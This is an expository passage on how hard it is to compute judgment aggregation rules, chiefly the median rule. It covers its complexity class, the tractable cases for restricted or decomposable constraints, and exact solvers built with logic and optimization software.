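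In general, finding the median decision is Θ₂ᵖ-complete. This means that a computer could do it quickly if it could get instant answers to a small number of NP-complete questions of the form "is there a consistent decision with at most *K* disagreements?". Each question can halve the range of possible totals, so the computer needs only a logarithmic number of them. With 101 voters and 20 issues, the total number of disagreements lies between 0 and 2,020, and 11 questions are enough to find the minimum.

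Endriss, de Haan and colleagues analysed eleven rules that always give consistent decisions, and all of them are at least this hard. Checking whether some member of the Condorcet set contains a given combination of answers is harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete). Finding one member is much easier, because sequential voting needs only a consistency check at each step. So whoever sets the order may have great power in principle but struggle to work out how to use it on a long and complicated agenda.

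How hard these rules are to compute depends heavily on the form of the constraint. *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation* (de Haan, 2018) shows that the median rule remains as hard as in the general case even if every link has a form like "if we hire both researchers, we need another office". The ranked-agenda rule is easy to compute for such links, which is a practical argument for it. If every link can be written with at most two literals, the median rule is easy too, because the majority answers are already consistent.

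The median rule is also easy to compute if the group can write its constraint as a logical circuit in which parts joined by "and" have no issues in common. A computer can find the best answers for each of those parts separately and add their scores, and where parts are joined by "or", it keeps the one with the better score. Translating a constraint into this form may take a very long time, but the group can do it before anyone votes and reuse the result in every later vote. De Haan shows that budget limits translate efficiently, and that the median decision is also manageable to compute when the links between issues form a nearly treelike network.

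People do compute median decisions, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. In *Declarative Approaches to Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation*, Conati, Niskanen and Järvisalo used general-purpose logic and optimization software to build exact algorithms for the median rule and eight others. On real preference data, these algorithms handled much larger problems than an earlier approach could. A court deciding three questions can find the median decision by hand.
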